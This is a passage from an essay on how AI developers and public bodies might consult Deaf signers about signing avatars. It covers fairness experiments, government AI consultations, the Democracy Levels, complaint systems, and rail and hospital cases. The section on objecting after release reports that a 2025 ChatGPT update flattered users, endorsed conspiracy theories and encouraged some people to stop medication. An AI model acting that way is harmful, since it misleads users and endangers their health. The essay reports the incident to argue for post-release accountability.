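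In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment that separated having a say from influencing the decision. An experimenter set students a goal to work towards. Some students gave their views beforehand, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. A sense of control over the result explained part, but not all, of the benefit of speaking.

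The students who spoke too late to influence the goal still had a higher opinion of the procedure. A developer's report that participants found a workshop fair is therefore very weak evidence that the workshop changed anything.

Having a say can also leave people more dissatisfied. In a 1977 experiment on unfair pay, Robert Folger found that this could happen when people's pay then failed to improve. One plausible reason is that workers who have complained can no longer blame a bad result on the manager's ignorance, because they know the manager heard them and didn't act. Signers who answer the same questions about avatars every year, and see no change in the avatar, are more like Folger's workers than like students in a single session.

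According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is fair. A courteous consultation is therefore more likely to improve a patient's opinion of the hospital than of the avatar.

### When decision-makers follow a panel, and when they overrule it

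Most of the people a developer wants to convince did not take part. To find out how outsiders react, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland to judge a fictional political decision. They varied at random whether a mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who hear from experts and deliberate, had considered the issue first. They also varied whether the final decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. They made every decision go against the respondent's preference, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it was made.

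When a mini-public took part, these losers thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result, but mostly only if the decision followed the mini-public's recommendation. It made no difference whether politicians or voters overruled it. If the same holds for companies, a developer can't expect its consultation with a Deaf panel to seem fairer because customers, rather than the developer itself, overruled the panel.

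The decision always went against what respondents wanted, so any panel whose recommendation was followed had also recommended against it. Respondents accepted the decision more readily when other citizens had studied the question and reached the same conclusion. When parliament or voters overruled a panel that had agreed with the respondent, the panel created very little goodwill toward the decision-makers. The gains came mainly from people with low political trust. A developer facing a distrustful community therefore has the most to gain from a panel, whether or not the distrust is deserved.

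Governments often overrule panels. Germann and colleagues cite the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, where the government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise modified another 37 per cent, leaving about a tenth intact.

Other experiments have found broadly similar results. Germann reviews this research in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* and lists Jacobs and Kaufmann among those who found that mini-publics tend to raise trust and belief in a decision's legitimacy. Van Dijk and Lefevere found that the gain can turn into a loss when decision-makers don't follow the advice. A company that expects to reject the advice might protect its image better by never asking for it, which is one more reason not to treat a good image as the goal.

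### Whether the panel looks like the public

Germann's own experiment, with 1,308 people in Ireland, tested how much the panel's makeup matters. Respondents read that parliament had decided whether to introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Parliament again decided against the respondent's preference, but this time always in line with the panel if there was one. Some respondents read that the panel closely mirrored the population. Others read that it had 5 or 20 percentage points too many university graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent.

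A panel that mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by 0.17, about 60 per cent of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, the average respondent who read about this panel would score higher than roughly 73 per cent of those who read that parliament had decided alone. When the panel overrepresented graduates by 5 points, the gain in fairness fell to 0.09. Larger biases could eliminate the gains.

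People evidently care about small distortions, at least when they see the exact figures. But this concern doesn't help signers. If 0.15 per cent of Americans use ASL, a panel with no signers underrepresents them by only 0.15 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the smallest bias Germann tested. A developer could describe such a panel as an excellent match for the country, and the public would probably agree.

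Both Irish experiments were about government decisions and used participants from the general public. A voter who loses on basic income may win next time. Signers are a minority in every national vote about signing, so they might react quite differently to another loss. A company's customers can't vote it out of office. The experiments are good evidence that people notice whether a panel's advice counts, but the numbers may not apply to a Deaf patient and a software company.

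### Three governments ask about AI

Real consultations on AI have had less clear-cut results. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) followed what happened when the United States, Colombia and Australia invited the public to comment on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
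| Time to comment | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of those published |
| What followed | A report to the White House | A final roadmap six days after comments closed | An interim response after five months |

Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 people, Colombia one for every 700,000 and the United States one for every million. At the American rate, half a million ASL users would be expected to send less than one submission. All three governments relied heavily on their own websites to collect comments. The American notice asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia published its draft two days before comments opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had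 trouble finding it.

The American agency said it had listened to concerns, but its report did not show how comments had affected it. Colombia's ministry credited citizens with improving the roadmap, although the final text kept the draft's structure and content without marking any changes. The ministry had six days to consider 73 comments, which was hardly enough time to rethink a national plan.

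Australia did better. It also held roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and its interim response paired the public's concerns with measures to address them, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policy. That seems a little harsh on Australia, where people asked for specialised oversight and got some, though the expert group lasted only until September 2024. The dispute is partly about the word "responsive", since a government can answer the public in detail without changing what it had planned to do.

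### Counting the disagreements

Developers like to report how many recommendations they adopted, but this is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a company has already made ten choices about an avatar when it consults a Deaf panel, which agrees with six and opposes four. If the company carries on as planned, it can truthfully say it followed the panel on 60 per cent of the questions, though the panel changed nothing. If the company changes one of the four choices the panel opposed, the figure rises to 70 per cent, even though the panel got its way on only a quarter of the disagreements.

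The share of disagreements with the company that the panel wins is much closer to what outsiders want to know, but nobody can calculate it unless the company writes down its plans before consulting the panel. A company that doesn't want competitors to see its plans could leave them with an auditor. The measure would still miss unpopular ideas that the company dropped once it knew it would have to face the panel. But it would have shown whether Meta's forums changed the company's plans or endorsed them.

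A recommendation can also be built into a model and barely change its output. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations in Montréal helped to produce 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. Mushkani used them to retrain an image generator, and residents then compared its pictures with those of the original model. The input shifted the model in the direction residents wanted, since they preferred the retrained model 700 times and the original 300 times, but they had no preference in 1,100 cases, more than half of the total. A company could likewise keep its promise to train on signers' preferences and still give them an avatar that looks much the same.

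### From advice to a binding decision

Arnstein's ladder ranks citizens' power in general. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers the Democracy Levels, a scale made for AI organisations. It measures how much of a particular decision has passed from the developer to a democratic process. The examples in the table apply the scale to rules on when a phone assistant may suggest a signing avatar.

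| Level | Who holds the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The developer decides alone | Staff write the rules |
| L1 | A democratic process advises | A panel makes suggestions, and staff decide what to do with them |
| L2 | The process produces a finished decision, which stands unless the developer changes or vetoes it by a method or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel writes the rules, and the company may change only those that break the law |
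| L3 | The decision binds the developer, so long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject | The company has to apply the panel's rules |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions | A new panel meets before each new version of the avatar |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | A standing council decides what triggers a panel and who sits on it |

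One company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can limit a binding promise to a set period, for example two years. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and describe Anthropic's public constitution as arguably a step from L0 to L1. The vote behind that constitution would have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided how it would accept or reject principles before seeing them. Anthropic would have given up very little by doing this, since it could have kept a veto.

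Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company. Its advice on general policy is only at L1. The board was not designed to represent the public. Meta has also held forums that do represent people, but their conclusions have not bound the company.

A higher level isn't always better for signers. If a phone maker promised to obey a vote of all its customers on avatars, it would reach L3, but the hearing majority would decide. Ovadya and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that an organisation might bind itself to a poorly made decision. They want it to check first whether participants were representative and well informed. They think the moral case for giving up power is stronger when a decision substantially affects outsiders who can't easily avoid the effects. This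 applies much more to a hospital's avatar than to an optional app.

### What can hold a developer to its word

The weakest commitment worth having is a published reply to each recommendation. Replying takes the developer some time, and it can still refuse everything, but it has to refuse in public and give reasons that others can check. The developer should also state what it will do and by when, since otherwise it could reply only that it has noted the suggestion.

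A commitment made before the results are known is harder to escape. At L2 the company has to state the grounds on which it may refuse, so refusing on any other ground visibly breaks its promise. Participants may also take more care if they know their text will take effect as written.

Voting seats give community members a say in the decision, but a few seats may have little effect on the outcome. Suppose two Deaf members of a nine-person board always vote together, and the board decides by simple majority. If each of the other seven is equally likely to vote either way, the pair decides the outcome about 55 per cent of the time. If each of the seven has a 90 per cent chance of favouring release, that falls to under 3 per cent. The two seats therefore have almost no influence when the rest of the board is united, which is when a minority most needs them. Requiring eight votes out of nine for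 release would let the pair block it.

A public body can also write conditions into its contracts. Mushkani proposes that cities require suppliers of AI for public space to allow audits, and that contracts include clauses on updates, renewed approval and an end date. A hospital's licence for an avatar could similarly lapse after a year unless Deaf patients had tested the current version. Such clauses depend on the hospital to enforce them, and it may not want to do so against a supplier it likes. English law lets a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a term, so a hospital in Leeds could give that right to the Deaf association.

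Audit rights let someone test what the developer says about itself. An auditor with access to the avatar's error records could check whether a fault that signers reported had gone away. Auditors also need the right to publish their findings, or at least to send them to someone who can act on them.

Legal duties survive a change of management, but they vary widely in what they require. Since 1946, American agencies have had to invite comments before they finalise most regulations, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones, but agencies don't have to do what the comments ask. The 2024 consultation on AI models led to a report instead of a regulation, so the agency had even fewer obligations. American disability rules demand more. They require public hospitals to give "primary consideration" to the communication aid that a disabled patient asks for, and a hospital that refuses has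 to show that something else works as well or that the request would be unduly burdensome. One patient's request can therefore carry more legal weight than the recommendations of a thousand-person panel, though the duty falls on the hospital and not on the avatar's developer.

### Objecting after release

A developer can have all of these commitments in place at launch and still miss problems that arise later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. They complained on social media, and about a week later OpenAI withdrew the update, although no panel had advised it to.

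In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest that users were lucky this fault made for entertaining posts. Reports that conversations with ChatGPT had fed people's spiritual delusions appeared at around the same time, mostly on Reddit, and led to no comparable response, perhaps also because the problem was harder to fix. Dai and colleagues propose a standing system in which people affected by an AI system report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action.

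Part of their argument is that a government's legitimacy depends on citizens' continuing consent, so citizens need some way to withdraw that consent for as long as the government holds power. Most proposals for democratic AI let the public shape a system only before release. By the same reasoning, people who helped write a chatbot's rules in 2023 have not agreed to whatever it does in 2026.

However, a complaint is much weaker than a withdrawal of consent if the developer can file it away and do nothing. Whether complaints lead to changes depends a lot on who runs the reporting system. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer can fix a fault directly but may ignore the reports, while an outside body can't change the model but can bring in journalists or lawyers. A hospital that buys an avatar is in between, since it can press the supplier for changes or stop using the product.

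It matters whether people's reports are combined, as well as whether people can make them. An American consumer agency passes complaints about financial companies to those companies, which have to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that resulted from overall patterns in the agency's complaint database. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects, by contrast, is designed to detect patterns. Its reports helped researchers establish that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination appeared to be limited to younger men, which nobody could have seen from a single case.

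That example is encouraging for small groups, but only if somebody analyses the data by group. Suppose a health app has 100,000 users, of whom 150 sign, and the company promises to review any feature that 1 per cent of users report. Even if all 150 signers reported the avatar, they would make up only 0.15 per cent of users. If the company counted signers separately, ten reports from them would come to nearly 7 per cent of the group. Dai and colleagues describe a similar method, which searches reports for subgroups that suffer a disproportionate share of the harm, and they think it could have identified the younger men sooner. The method can find signers only if the reporting form asks whether people sign. The company would also need to accept reports in sign language and employ somebody who understands them.

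Reports could then start a binding process as well as inform the developer. Under L4 of the Democracy Levels, such a process starts when a set condition is met, and that condition could be a number of complaints. For example, if 5 per cent of signers reported misunderstanding a medical instruction, the avatar would go back to a Deaf panel with the power to decide whether it stayed in use.

### What a developer can't hand over

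Developers reply that they can't let the public decide everything. A panel can't authorise a company to break the law, a vote won't make an unsafe product safe, and some choices need engineers. This is true, and advocates of participation mostly accept it. The L3 commitment in the Democracy Levels covers only what is feasible, and Ovadya and colleagues include emergencies and clear existing law among the reasons to aim for a lower level.

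Questions of safety and questions of values need different treatment. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts firm limits on safety, legality and privacy first, after which lasting disagreement about values may go to a participatory decision. For a sign-language avatar, signing the right dose of a medicine is a matter of safety, while using regional signs is largely a matter of values. A company that decided whether to use regional signs on "safety grounds" would owe people an explanation.

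The safety argument doesn't always favour the developer, either. Bao and colleagues point out that an answer acceptable to most people can systematically fail a minority, and that an average score hides this. A signing avatar may pass every test hearing engineers know how to run and still leave out a negation. Signers are the most likely to notice the omission, so excluding them from safety decisions makes the product less safe.

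Emergencies justify acting without the panel, but mainly to switch an avatar off. If an avatar starts giving wrong doses on a Saturday night, staff should switch it off at once. They don't need the same freedom to switch it back on, so the company could let any senior engineer withdraw the avatar but require the panel's agreement before it returns.

Someone still has to decide whether a recommendation is technically impossible. If the developer decides, it can reject any unwelcome request by calling it impossible. Bachmann and colleagues worry about technical arguments overriding public input in this way, which is one reason they want people to set each group's weight democratically. For an avatar, the company and the Deaf association could agree on an outside engineer to make this judgment before any dispute arises.

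Suppose a Deaf panel asks a company to remove the recordings of any signer who withdraws, and the company replies that this is "not feasible at this time". The panel cannot tell whether the obstacle is the technology, the cost or a manager who dislikes the idea. A rival company receives the same request, but it had explained its limits to its panel at the first meeting. It could delete videos within 30 days, but it could remove their influence on its AI only when it trained the next model. It also told the panel that an outside engineer had confirmed this. The two companies may end up deleting the same files, but the rival's panel could spend its time on what was still open, such as how soon the next model should come, and anyone who doubted the limit could ask the engineer.

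A company can also be open about which decisions it reserves for itself, but reserve so many that the panel has nothing important left to decide. If it reserves the release date, the price, the training data and the choice of hospitals, the panel may be left with minor choices, such as the colour of the avatar's shirt. The company should therefore publish the list of reserved decisions before anyone agrees to take part, so that Deaf people can decide whether what remains is worth their time.

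## The three models applied to signing avatars

A rail operator that wants an avatar to sign recorded announcements could consult people in the same ways as a hospital that wants AI to replace its interpreters, but the two need different things from the consultation. Railways already use computer-generated signing. The hospital's decision is still hypothetical, since no hospital appears to have replaced its interpreters at appointments with an AI system.

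### Where avatars sign now

In Britain, passengers may see a human signer or a computer-generated one, depending on who runs the station or train. DFTO's *World Hearing Day 2026* (2026) lists what the publicly owned train operators use. South Western Railway uses AI from the company Signapse to send signed travel information to passengers' phones. Passengers at West Midlands Railway stations can scan a code to get directions from an avatar. Northern has signed announcements on more than 240 trains.

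Network Rail, which manages many of the largest stations, uses pre-recorded videos. A minister at the Department for Transport (2026) told parliament that it uses these instead of AI-generated signing because of feedback from the Deaf community, but did not say who gave the feedback. *Sign language announcements at Euston station* (ianVisits, 2021) reports that interpreters recorded a library of standard messages and could sign and upload a new one within an hour. That is fast enough for a weekend closure but far too slow for a platform change five minutes before departure, which is the best practical argument for an avatar.

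Deaf people have been involved in most of these projects. Zero Project's *AI-driven photorealistic sign language translation for public communication* reports that deaf people make up 30 per cent of Signapse's team and that a deaf Impact Officer leads its community engagement. The British Deaf Association worked with Network Rail on the screens in Edinburgh and Glasgow, according to Rail Technology Magazine. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether passengers understand the AI signing. RailUK's *Northern to introduce British Sign Language announcements on all of its trains* mentions positive feedback from a trial but gives no figures. Zero Project credits Signapse with reaching 100 million passengers, but this must include passengers who don't sign, since Britain has far fewer signers than that.

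The British Deaf Association has given the most favourable judgement of any Deaf organisation, saying in April 2025 that AI translation appears to work effectively in narrow settings such as station displays. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars* (Oncins, 2026) finds that current avatars still do not reproduce facial expressions, posture and natural-looking language well.

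Vienna's transport operator, Wiener Linien, has tested Iris, an avatar that signs disruption notices. According to *Reference Project*, an account by the avatar's maker, SiMAX, the system can translate about 5,000 stops and 30 kinds of disruption in advance. These combine into 150,000 possible messages, too many to film one by one. An accessibility representative of the operator's parent company said that a team of deaf passengers had helped develop and test the app from the start.

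The signing was still poor. ÖGLB's *Neues Jahr, neue Herausforderungen* (2025), a newsletter from the Austrian Deaf association, quotes Katta Spiel of the Vienna University of Technology, who found some of it hard to understand and at least one video incomplete. In one case Iris signed "extended waiting times" where the written notice said "irregular intervals". The passengers who most need Iris don't read German well, so they could not spot the mismatch. AccessibleEU's *Vienna* nevertheless lists Iris among the achievements of a city that won the European Union's accessibility award for 2025.

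Courts and hospitals still seem to rely on human interpreters. *Use and challenges of national sign languages in EU Member States* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) finds that interpreting is widely available in courts, although practical obstacles remain. In Britain, *Public Sector* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025) quotes a minister as saying that the government knew of no digital public service using AI-generated British Sign Language (BSL). Yet state-owned Northern had planned to put Signapse's signing on all its trains that year. Either the government did not count train announcements as a digital service, or nobody was tracking such uses.

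### The rail operator's decision

Suppose an operator wants an avatar to sign announcements about platforms, delays and closures. It could consult people in four ways.

| Exercise | Question it would answer | Who would be in the room | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll of the public | How much is signed information worth compared with lifts or extra staff? | 400 people, probably one signer or none | £200,000, six to nine months (estimate) |
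| Representative panel | Which option do passengers in general prefer? | 1,000 people answering alone, one or two of them signers | £20,000, one month (estimate) |
| Panel of signers | Can signers understand the avatar, and where would they accept it? | 20 to 60 signers | £60,000, three months (documented budget) |
| Association veto | Do signers' representatives accept this use on these terms? | A board of about ten | £10,000 for the board's time, two months (estimate) |

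The estimates are rough. Paying 400 people £150 each for a weekend would cost £60,000, excluding the cost of hiring experts and writing briefings.

The figure for signers comes from Transport Focus' *Qualitative research* (2025), in which the British passenger watchdog offered £60,000 for three months of research with BSL users. It wanted to know whether they accept AI signing for planned information and for disruption, and whether a single version of BSL would suit every region. The researchers had to work in BSL or with good interpreters. The University of Manchester won the contract from eight bids (Transport Focus, 2025).

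Three months was probably optimistic. Alliance Scotland's *Are you a Deaf BSL user who travels by train?* (2026) shows the university still recruiting in mid-April, two weeks before the contract was due to end, and no findings appear to have come out by early December. But a study like this one would add only about 7 per cent to the cost of a national service. Rail Delivery Group's *National Rail British Sign Language Customer Information Service* (2025) put the total value of a planned one at an estimated £900,000, for a three-year contract that could be extended to six.

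The deliberative poll would give unreliable results if the operator used it to judge the quality of the signing, since hearing participants could not tell whether an avatar had signed the right platform. The representative panel has the same problem, and the operator could also present general support for BSL announcements as support for its particular avatar.

A panel of signers can judge the signing but may leave out some of the people the avatar could help most. The Manchester researchers asked people to document a journey they would normally make, which excludes anyone who has given up on trains. *Major report reveals public transport inaccessible to thousands of deaf people* (Price, 2026) describes a charity's warning that Welsh public transport shuts out deaf passengers and others with hearing loss.

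The result of a veto would depend heavily on the association. The British Deaf Association would probably approve a station avatar on reasonable terms. Its Austrian counterpart, ÖGLB, might have blocked Iris, since its president, Helene Jarmer, warned that technology must not create an illusion of accessibility. ÖGLB's *Sprache ist ein Menschenrecht* (2024) invited readers to rate Iris as great, a good idea that they disliked in practice, or bad. Hearing people could answer too, but a second question let ÖGLB separate their answers. Only ÖGLB could see the results, and its January newsletter reported mixed feelings without giving numbers. If ÖGLB had held a veto, supporters of Iris could not have checked whether a refusal reflected the survey.

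For routine announcements, a panel of signers is probably enough, as long as the operator also tests comprehension and publishes the results. Emergency messages need more caution. GMU's *Sind Avatare die ideale Lösung?* (2022), a German statement on avatars, compares a warning signed without facial expression to one spoken in a monotone, which people take less seriously than a panicked voice. A railway needs only a few evacuation messages, and they rarely change, so it can film a person signing them in advance.

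### The hospital's decision

Interpreting at a medical appointment is much harder to check than a translated announcement because the appointment is a conversation. The British Deaf Association points out that someone can review a recorded translation before patients see it, but live interpreting has to be corrected as it happens. Interpreters also take an active part, stopping the doctor when something is unclear. A deaf contributor to the association's paper asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?"

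The law also limits what any consultation can authorise. The *Deaf Customers Landing Page* of Signalise, a British interpreting co-operative, tells patients that doctors and hospitals have a legal duty to book them a BSL interpreter. A panel's vote for AI would not release a hospital in England from that duty.

A deliberative poll could show the hospital how much an informed public would spend on interpreting when other patients also need the money. The few hundred participants would have a stake in that question as taxpayers and patients. They could easily see how much the hospital would save, but hardly any of them could spot a mistake in the signing. A representative panel would be quicker and cheaper but worse, because most members would have to imagine being a Deaf patient, and they might think of using a translation app to order lunch abroad. Each would cost about as much and take about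 as long as it did in the rail case.

A panel of eleven signers could try the system in mock appointments and then repeat the doctor's instructions in sign language. Eleven people would be enough to notice that the system cannot ask for clarification, but far too few to measure rare errors. If one appointment in 100 contains a dangerous mistake, there is a 90 per cent chance that eleven appointments will include none. The hospital would need about 300 appointments for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

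A serious test of an AI interpreter could take more than a year, judging by a trial in Bogotá. *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients* (Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared human interpreters on a video screen with the usual ways of communicating. The trial ran from August 2023 to October 2024 and assessed 377 people to find 210 participants.

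Giving a national association a veto would instead show whether signers' representatives accept the loss of human interpreters. The association might need only two months to reply, but if it refused, the hospital would go on paying for interpreters. A refusal would be a bigger danger to patients who rarely get an interpreter anyway. Cregor (2026), in *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*, reports that the charity acted because of shortages in the National Health Service. Such an organisation knows the problem at first hand, but if it held the veto, it would also be judging a competitor to its own service.

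A veto over replacement seems justified despite these risks, because patients cannot avoid the result. The association should still base its decision on a test by signers.

### Errors, stakes and alternatives

Complaints can help a railway correct its signing avatar, but a hospital might receive none about its avatar's most dangerous errors. A passenger who misses a train because the avatar gave the wrong platform finds out within minutes and can complain. A patient who misunderstands a dose may go home satisfied and never learn why the medicine failed.

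Some decisions are also harder to undo than others. A railway with a library of recorded videos can switch the avatar off and go back to the videos the same day. A hospital that has ended its interpreting contract may find after a year that the interpreters have taken other work, so an approval that seemed reversible may have become practically permanent.

A signing avatar has to beat the human alternative. The Bogotá trial gives reason not to assume that any interpreter on a screen solves the problem. Patients with video interpreters gave better ratings for how far the doctor encouraged them to talk and involved them in decisions. For understanding, the odds of a better rating were 1.33 times as high, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 2.23, so the trial could not show whether video interpreting improved understanding.

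The comparison was imperfect because patients in the other group could arrange their own interpreters. The appointments were routine check-ups, and the patients rated the communication but were not tested on what they had understood. A developer could run a similar trial comparing an avatar with written notes and report higher ratings even if patients understood no more than before. A fair trial would compare the avatar with the best human service the hospital could reasonably provide. *Artisight introduces voice-activated interpreters into hospital platform* (Venna, 2025) describes American hospitals where staff can summon a remote medical interpreter at any hour, including one who uses American Sign Language.

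These differences depend more on the avatar's task than on the building where it is used. The BSL Advisory Board's *Locked out*, a report on health care for deaf and deafblind people in Britain, reports that they have trouble knowing when a receptionist has called their name in a waiting room. An avatar that signs names on a screen there is much more like a station announcement than a medical interpreter. A panel of signers would probably be enough for that use, even if the association held a veto over avatars in appointments.

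### Scoring the models

In the table, 0 means the model does little to meet the condition, 1 means it can meet the condition in part or if the organiser takes extra steps, and 2 means it largely meets the condition on its own. The scores are judgements about each model as a developer would normally run it.

| | Deliberative poll | Representative panel | Panel of signers | Association veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
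| Defining the problem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking early | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Taking part in one's own language | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing burdens and gains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consent to the use of data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Power to refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uptake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The veto's score of 2 for asking early is debatable, since a company can bring a finished product to an association. But a company that waits that long risks losing its whole investment, so it has a strong reason to come sooner. The veto scores only 1 for defining the problem because the association reacts to other people's proposals. It also scores 1 for uptake because the company must accept a refusal but can ignore suggestions for improving the avatar.

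The uptake score reflects what participants can insist on, which is why a panel of signers gets a 0. Feedback from Deaf people did affect Network Rail's choice of recorded videos, but nothing suggests that Network Rail had to listen. An operator could raise the score to 1 by promising a public answer to every recommendation, or to 2 by agreeing in advance to follow the panel.

The deliberative poll scores 0 for sharing burdens because a lone signer would have to spend the weekend teaching everyone else. The representative panel scores 1 because it requires much less of each person, although participants gain no share in the product.

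Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because a high score for language cannot make up for training on videos that people never agreed to share. The conditions also come from Deaf people's objections, so they favour models led by signers. A table based on taxpayers' objections would include the condition that other uses of the money get a fair hearing, and the deliberative poll would do much better.

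### Combining them

The three models could work together if each handled the part it suits. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering AI interpreting. Nobody appears to have tried the following arrangement, and its numbers are illustrative.

Before anyone writes a tender, the hospitals pay a panel of 24 signers to meet in BSL, including people who learned BSL late and people from districts with few interpreters. The panel starts by changing the question from "Can AI replace our interpreters?" to "How can patients get an interpreter at night?" It also decides that the hospitals may not use AI when a patient consents to surgery or receives a serious diagnosis, that they must provide a human interpreter to any patient who asks for one, and that spending on human interpreters may not fall.

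Then 300 local residents deliberate about how to spend an extra £500,000 a year. They can fund human video interpreters at night, an AI trial for the hours when no interpreter is available, or something unrelated, such as shorter waiting lists. Members of the signers' panel give evidence in BSL. The residents cannot remove the limits, but they can decide that the AI trial is not worth the money.

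If the trial goes ahead, the contract gives the national Deaf association the right to suspend it when the avatars fail agreed tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Sign Language* (2025) describes a 14-point standard that British government digital services are assessed against before they go live. The hospitals would also need to keep testing after launch. Every three months, 100 patients repeat the doctor's main instructions in sign language, and a Deaf assessor and a human interpreter compare their answers with what the doctor said. If fewer than 90 patients get the instructions right, the association can suspend the service that day.

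A system with a true success rate of 95 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of failing such a test. A system with a true rate of only 80 per cent would fail about 99 per cent of the time. That same system would pass a test of ten patients with a pass mark of nine 38 per cent of the time. The hospitals should also run the test with human interpreters, since the Bogotá results give little reason to assume that their patients would all pass.

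A separate rule could allow suspension after a single dangerous error. Each round of tests has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such error if they occur in one appointment in 100, but only about a 10 per cent chance if they occur in one in 1,000, so the association would also need reports from ordinary appointments.

### Where the combination could fail

The power to suspend the system is useless if patients would then have no interpreters, because an association that knows this will hesitate to stop even a bad system. The hospitals would have to keep a human video service under contract, which could use up much of the money they hoped to save.

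People will also disagree about which questions belong to which group. Managers may describe the number of interpreting hours as a matter of cost, while signers see it as a limit. If the hospitals settle these disagreements, they can move any inconvenient limit into the public's part of the process. An outside arbitrator would help, but both sides would have to agree on one before the first dispute.

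The signers' panel might protect patients who already have interpreters but harm those who don't. A strict rule against using AI at a serious diagnosis could leave a patient with no interpretation if the diagnosis comes at three in the morning and no interpreter answers. The panel could allow an exception if the patient agrees and has a second conversation with a human interpreter the next day. Staff might come to rely on the exception, so the hospitals should publish how often they use it.

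A developer could train its system on the kinds of instruction that appear in the tests, or change the model the week after passing. The assessors should therefore keep the test material secret and test every major update. Testing each update would delay improvements as well as faulty changes.

The time required is also a serious drawback. Three months for the signers, six to nine for the public and a year for a proper first trial add up to about two years. One national exercise could serve every hospital and spread the expense, but the association would then be responsible for decisions that affect the whole country, perhaps with only a few staff to check the results.

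None of these groups can consent on behalf of the signers whose recordings trained the system. The association could demand proof that those signers consented before the trial begins. A developer that licensed its model from another company might have no such proof, and the hospitals would then have to decide whether to look for another supplier or give up the trial.
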